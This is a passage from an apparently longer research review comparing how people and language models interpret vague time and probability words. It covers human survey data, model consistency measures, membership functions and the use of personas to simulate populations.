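*Question Answering over Linked Data with Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Schmidt, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such a cut-off to answer questions about activities in a smart home. The system converts "recently" into a fixed interval and searches a database for events inside it. A language model helps choose the database query, but the factorized model supplies the interval. For new activities, the researchers estimate the time scale from the activity's typical duration and frequency, although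 this works only for daily activities that last minutes or hours.

They also write that language models are worse than people at identifying the time ranges these words describe, and they credit this result to the work that introduced the factorized model. The paper on that model reports no test of a language model, so the claim is weak evidence until the test itself is available. Such a test would provide almost exactly the missing comparison for "recently".

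The answer can also depend on whether the question asks which time "recently" fits best or when the event happened. In the factorized model, "recently" fits best when the event has only just happened. But if someone mentions Tom's recent birthday, few people would guess that it was today. They would more likely pick a time somewhere within the range that the word allows.

Neuroscience News' *When Three Months From Now Feel Right Around the Corner* (2018) covers a study in which people estimated when an unknown future event would happen. Those who were thinking more abstractly estimated that the event was more days away but felt that it was closer. If "soon" partly expresses that feeling, a model could match people's use of the word but not their estimates in days, or the reverse.

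### "Soon" and other words about the future

Searches found no study comparing how people and models interpret "soon", "shortly", "later" or "as soon as possible", and none on vague deadlines in requests to assistants. Some human data could serve as a benchmark, and several experiments have tested how models handle time limits.

The most useful human data are about how long something will last. Cao and Schuster (2025), in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, showed British participants a man in an airport queue next to a sign with the expected waiting time. The participants divided 100 points between things he might say on the phone, such as that he would be there "for a bit" or "for a while". On average, "for a bit" got 56 points when the sign showed 15 minutes and 8 when it showed 45. "For a while" rose from 6 points at 5 minutes to 46 at an hour. The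 two phrases got about the same number of points at half an hour.

The situation also mattered. When a woman who felt unwell said she would lie down "for a bit", the phrase averaged between 35 and 48 points for every duration from 5 minutes to an hour. The averages come from only 17 people for the queue and 15 for the woman lying down.

In a second experiment with 60 new participants, half repeatedly heard the man say "for a bit" when the sign showed 30 minutes, and half heard him say "for a while". The first group then expected him to use "for a bit" for a wider range of times than the second group. Cao and Schuster conclude that listeners learn what a particular speaker means by these phrases, although the two groups had also seen different waiting times. A model given the phrase in a single prompt has no earlier examples of how the speaker uses it, so the first experiment is the fairer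 benchmark.

Another possible source is what people write before an event. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) matched time expressions in Dutch tweets, including *straks* ("later"), with the time left until the event. The times for a single expression often clustered at the low end. But the data record when people used a word, not how long a reader would expect to wait.

Some work on language models deliberately avoids assigning numbers to vague time expressions. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025), which translates time expressions into a formal code, records "within a few days" as an unspecified number of days and treats "3 days" as a mistake. This makes sense for a system that shouldn't add false precision, but a benchmark built on the rule can't test how many days a model would assign to the phrase.

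*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) examines how models respond to requests for a quick answer, and *AgentTime* (2026) describes several tests of agents under deadlines and time budgets. Such tests can detect whether a model hurries, but they can't measure its estimate of how much time it has.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models had to negotiate a deal within a time limit. Some received a numerical countdown, while others saw a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. With a six-minute limit, the models with the vague reminder closed significantly more deals. They may have been following the instruction to act urgently, which would have the same effect whether they took "approaching" to mean ten seconds or five minutes.

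The closest comparison with people involves an unstated limit on how old information can be. For example, someone who asks an assistant about the weather wants recent information, so the assistant must decide whether an earlier forecast is still recent enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) collected people's preferences on whether an assistant should look something up again or answer directly after different amounts of time. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a normalized measure of agreement with those preferences. Part of the disagreement could come from different views on when a search is worthwhile, rather than on how long information stays recent.

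An assistant that promises its own results "soon" may also be unable to predict how long the work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated their own working time by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. If a model predicts two minutes, it may finish in 17 to 30 seconds, so even a user who reads "soon" exactly as the model does would expect a longer wait than necessary.

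## Does a model's number stand for one reader or for a population?

If a model gives 70% as the meaning of "likely", that number could be one particular reader's answer, even though other readers would say 60% or 90%. It could also be the average or most common answer in a population, or one person's answer drawn at random, so that common answers come up more often than rare ones. In published tests, the better models mostly gave the most common human answer, or one close to it, and their answers varied far less than people's do. Their numbers are therefore a reasonable guide to a typical reader's answer, but a poor guide to how much readers differ.

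A single answer of 70 would be plausible in each of these cases, but repeated answers can help tell them apart. One reader's answers should vary a little, a population's average or most common answer shouldn't vary at all, and random picks from a population should vary as much as different people's answers do.

### One person's meaning is already a range

Even for one person, 70% may be only the best of many acceptable numbers. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) showed this with spinners, which represent a probability as an area instead of a number. Participants judged how much better a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described one spinner's probability than another's. From these comparisons, the researchers calculated each person's membership function for the word, a curve that shows how well it fits every probability. The curves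 predicted the same people's answers in a second task, in which they judged how much better one word described a probability than another word did. The differences between people were "large but stable".

*Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) tested this stability with 20 graduate students, who repeated the tasks in a second session, usually a day or two later. Each student's curves changed little between sessions but differed substantially from other students' curves. The curves were wider when students rated how well a phrase described a single spinner than when they compared two spinners. For "possible", the spinners only covered probabilities from 32% to 77%, so the experiment couldn't identify students who take the word to mean little more than "not impossible".

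Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, report that most people's curves cover a wide range of probabilities. The few narrow ones generally belong to phrases such as "toss-up" and "even odds". They also describe how to summarise a curve with an average and a measure of spread, weighting each probability by how well the word fits it. Suppose that, for one reader, the fit of "likely" is 0.2 at 50%, 0.6 at 60%, 1 at 70%, 0.8 at 80% and 0.4 at 90%. If μ(*p*) is the fit at probability *p*, then

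average = Σ *p* μ(*p*) / Σ μ(*p*) = 216/3 = 72

spread = √(Σ (*p* − 72)² μ(*p*) / Σ μ(*p*)) = √(368/3) ≈ 11

The fits add up to 3 rather than 1 because a membership function is not a probability distribution. A fit of 0.8 at 80% doesn't mean that this reader would answer 80% in four surveys out of five. She might answer 70% every time and still think 80% fits the word well.

A survey of many people can produce a similar curve for a different reason. Reagan and colleagues plotted how many people chose each number as the best match for an expression. Budescu and Wallsten warn that such pooled curves are hard to interpret, because the same curve could come from people who each have an exact but different meaning for the word, or from people who all accept the same wide range and happen to choose different numbers from it.

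Averaging membership functions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one reader accepts only numbers between 50 and 70 for a word, with 60 fitting best, and another accepts only numbers between 80 and 100, with 90 fitting best. Their average curve has two peaks and is zero at 75, which is the average of their best numbers. Neither average describes either reader, and Rapoport and colleagues call averaging different people's curves "meaningless".

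Wintle and colleagues drew such curves as triangles from each participant's lowest, best and highest estimates. They averaged the triangles to find suitable boundaries between neighbouring phrases in an official vocabulary. An average makes sense for that purpose because everyone has to share the same boundaries.

People also differ in how they interpret vague quantifiers. According to *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, the threshold varies more from person to person for "most" than for "more than half", and these differences are systematic rather than just noise in people's answers.

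If a person understands a vague word as a range, a single-number answer leaves out most of that range. Budescu and Wallsten assume that people keep the whole range in mind when they can and narrow it, to a single point if necessary, when a task requires it. Most experiments on models and probability words also ask for one number, so a model that always answers 70 might still accept 60 or 80 if asked about them. Asking models to rate how well a word fits may not reveal a range either, because the models in Wong and colleagues' photograph experiment nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 100, when they gave numbers at all.

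### The most common answer, with little variation

Belem and colleagues measured the spread of models' readings with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers. The table gives this range in percentage points, averaged over the phrases, for the uncheckable statements.

| Who answered | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 1.92 | 3.08 |
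| GPT-4o | 3.85 | 39.15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.23 | – |
| ChatGPT | 4.62 | 9.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5.00 | – |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 15.38 | 21.54 |
| Gemma (2B) | 23.08 | 19.62 |
| OLMo (7B) | 36.54 | 39.23 |

The figure for people is 15.00, so at temperature 0 the six models at the top of the table had at most a third of the human spread, and GPT-4 had about a thirteenth. These averages appear to cover 13 of the 14 phrases, in which case GPT-4's spreads would add up to 15 points. Because the answers were in steps of 5, the middle half of GPT-4's answers was probably a single number for at least ten phrases.

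The human and model figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the human spread comes mainly from differences between people, while a model's spread at temperature 0 comes from differences between statements. Tang and colleagues used ten similar sentences about habits, and a model's spread across them was sometimes zero.

A model's readings can vary as much as people's and still differ from them on average. Llama 3 (8B) had almost exactly the human spread at temperature 0, but its average readings were 12 points from people's. OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B) varied more than people, and their averages were even further from people's.

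Running a model at temperature 0 is also an unfair test of whether it has learned how much people differ. Even a model that gave each number a probability equal to the share of people who choose it would give the same answer every time at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its answers would vary as much as people's.

GPT-4 fails this fairer test. Its spread didn't change, so for most phrases it must already have put nearly all of its probability on one number. ChatGPT's spread roughly doubled but reached only 60% of the human figure. All the models in the study had received further training to follow instructions, so the results can't show whether that training narrowed their answers.

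GPT-4o's apparent shift from too little variation to far too much is probably an artefact of the −1 that Belem and colleagues recorded for tokens that weren't numbers. If a model puts 40% of its probability on words such as "The" and the rest on 50, its interquartile range will be 51, from −1 to 50, even though 50 is the only number it ever gives.

Raising ChatGPT's temperature to 1, which makes its answers vary more, made it less likely to match a randomly chosen person but brought its answers as a whole closer to people's. Its proportional agreement, the chance of such a match, fell from 19.7% to 16.4%. The Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's, which is the average number of points by which answers would have to move to turn one set into the other, fell from 9.26 to 7.65.

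Both changes make sense in the invented example of 123 people who read "likely", of whom 18 say 60%, 37 say 70%, 25 say 75%, 25 say 80% and 18 say 90%. A model that always says 70 matches 30% of them, and its Wasserstein distance from the group is

(18 × 10 + 37 × 0 + 25 × 5 + 25 × 10 + 18 × 20)/123 ≈ 7.4

A model that picks answers at random in the same proportions as the group matches people's answers only 22% of the time, but over many answers the distance between its distribution and the group's shrinks towards zero. No model can do best on both measures unless everyone in the group gives the same answer.

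### Average or most common?

GPT-4's high agreement suggests its number is usually closer to the most common human answer than to the human average. For "almost certain" and "uncertain", GPT-4 and several other models had identical agreement scores, presumably because they all gave the most common answer every time.

People's most common answer and their average answer are often close, so for many words it hardly matters which one a model gives. The clearest exception is "possible", for which people's most common answer was 50 and their average was 37. The average of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested was close to 50.

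A reader who gave the most common answer to every phrase would be extremely unusual. In Belem and colleagues' data, the most common answer accounts for 27.6% of responses on average. If people's answers to different phrases were independent, the chance of giving the most common answer to all 14 would be at most

0.276¹⁴ ≈ 1 in 67 million

The true chance is probably higher, since someone who gives a typical number for "likely" may also give a typical number for "very likely". GPT-4 didn't give the most common answer every time either. But a model that comes close to the most common answer on most phrases is more like a summary of many readers than like any one reader.

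### One person's noise

A model's answers could still vary as one person's do from one occasion to the next. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found such a resemblance, though for the probabilities of events rather than the meanings of words. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models questions such as how likely a randomly chosen day in England in 2025 was to be rainy, and sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as people's repeated judgments of the same event do.

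One explanation for the human pattern is that people estimate a probability from a small sample of remembered or imagined cases. Someone might think of *N* days, count the rainy ones, and then add β rainy and β dry days to avoid extreme conclusions. If each day that comes to mind has a probability θ of being rainy, the person's estimates will have

mean = (*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β)

variance = *N*θ(1 − θ)/(*N* + 2β)²

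With ten days and β = 1, an underlying probability of 50% produces estimates that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. For an underlying probability of 95%, the estimates average 87.5%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. In each family, the larger models' estimates varied less and were pulled less towards the middle, as if they came from a larger sample. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation for the models as well, but acknowledge that a rival explanation, in which random noise corrupts the sample, fits the answers about equally well.

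This pattern doesn't hold for how people interpret words. People hardly disagree about what "about even" means, even though the pattern predicts the most variation there. Understanding the phrase doesn't require them to estimate an uncertain frequency, such as how often it rains in England.

A fair comparison for words would need the same people's repeated readings. The variance of a group's answers combines two kinds of variation:

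total variance = variance between people + variance within each person

The variance within a person can be estimated by having many people read the same word twice and averaging half the squared difference between each person's two answers. If everyone's two answers differ by 10 points, the standard deviation within a person is 10/√2 ≈ 7 points. Belem and colleagues had each participant read every phrase twice, in different statements, so this estimate could be calculated from their data, but they report only the combined spread. GPT-4's answers varied so little that it was probably more consistent than a typical person, as well as more consistent than a group.

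### What explanations do to the spread

Low variation isn't confined to models from 2024. Petridis and colleagues found that several frontier models, the most capable in their test, gave almost the same answer each time for nearly every word, even at default temperatures. Other models varied more, and asking them to explain their answers usually made them more consistent. The effect was clearest for "very unlikely", where every model that had varied substantially became clearly more consistent.

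Asking for an explanation also made the models differ more from one another, though Petridis and colleagues don't say by how much. With this combination, the models look a little like a group of people, who each tend to give a word a stable meaning but disagree with one another about what it is.

The resemblance is probably superficial. Part of the divergence came from a few small models moving further from the human averages. Most of the models also come from one company, which makes them a poor sample of readers. Answers from many models will vary somewhat, but there is no reason to expect that variation to match the variation between people.

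For "possible", asking for an explanation had the opposite effect on several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and made their answers vary sharply. Petridis and colleagues suggest that a model may use different meanings of the word on different occasions when it writes an explanation, but defaults to one when it gives only a number. If so, these models have learned both of the common human readings of "possible", even though their usual answers reflect only one.

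The study didn't formally test whether the answers form two groups, because it had only ten per model. Greater variation alone doesn't show that there are two groups. If a model answers 10 five times and 50 five times, the standard deviation is 20. Ten answers spaced evenly from 0 to 63 have almost the same standard deviation but form no groups. The written explanations could be better evidence. If answers near 0 came with explanations that "possible" only rules out impossibility, and answers near 50 came with explanations that the word leaves the outcome open, the variation would reflect two meanings and not just noise.

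### When 5 points change everything

Whether the missing spread matters depends on how people use the number. Suppose the 123 invented readers hear that a storm is "likely", and each cancels a picnic if they take this to mean a chance of at least 75%. Then 25 + 25 + 18 = 68 of them, or 55%, would cancel. An organiser who used a model to predict their decisions would get very different results depending on whether its number stands for one reader or for the population.

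| How the model answers | Predicted cancellations |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer, 70 | 0% |
| Always the mean, 74.5 | 0% |
| Always the median, 75 | 100% |
| A random pick from people's answers | 55% on average |

The first three models are within 5 points of the median reader, yet they predict that everyone or no one will cancel, because a single number can't represent a split in the group. The size of the error depends on the threshold. If people cancelled at 70% or above, 85% of them would do so, while all three models would predict 100%.

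The random model would be a poor choice for helping one person. If a user asked twice what her doctor meant by "likely", she might get 60% the first time and 90% the second. The most common answer is a better guess when nothing else is known about the doctor, though it would still be wrong for most of the people in this example.

A strict threshold is also a simplification of how people decide. The reader in the earlier example gives 70 as her best number but thinks 80 fits well too, so she might cancel the picnic anyway to be safe.

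### Personas and requested distributions

Researchers who want to use models in place of survey participants need answers that vary as people's do. Belem and colleagues ask whose behaviour a model is simulating if it matches the population's typical reading but lacks its diversity. Like Petridis and colleagues, they asked models for one number at a time and gave them no personal background, so both sets of results show how models answer by default. Researchers could try to recover the spread by having a model answer in the role of many different people, or by asking it how people's answers would be distributed.

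Prompts that describe a person, known as personas, often specify details such as age, sex and education. Even if a model adjusted its readings for these details exactly as people's readings differ, the spread would probably remain much too small. In Peasgood and colleagues' survey of frequency words, such details explained at most 2.4% of the variance in people's slider readings. If the readings of a word have a standard deviation of 13 points, a panel of personas that reproduced only these differences would have a standard deviation of

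13 × √0.024 ≈ 2 points

The corresponding share could be higher for probability words. But two people of the same age and education can still mean very different things by "likely", and the model cannot distinguish them if their personas leave those meanings out. A persona could state the meaning directly, for example by describing someone who calls anything above 50% likely. The answers would then vary more, but only because the researcher supplied the variation.

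Professional roles may not help much either. In the coordination game, GPT-4's readings changed little between the doctor and financial consultant roles, apart from two outliers, though Maloney and colleagues weren't trying to imitate a population.

Researchers could avoid inventing people by asking a model for a whole distribution, such as how many of 100 readers would choose each multiple of 5 for "likely". This tests whether the model can describe human disagreement, which it may be able to do even if its own answers never vary. In the picnic example, a model could answer 70 every time and still correctly predict that 55 of 100 people would say 75 or more.

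The wording of such a request matters because "which percentages could 'likely' mean?" might produce the range one reader would accept instead of the share of people who choose each number. Only the shares have to add up to 100%. A model could also do well because the University of Illinois survey is online and its results may have been in the training data. A stronger test would use new human answers or phrases that no published survey covers.

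In the coordination game, GPT-4's ambiguity ratings matched people's less well than its readings did. A model that accurately gives the typical reading of a word may therefore still estimate poorly how much people disagree about it. GPT-4 might do better if asked how many people would give each answer.
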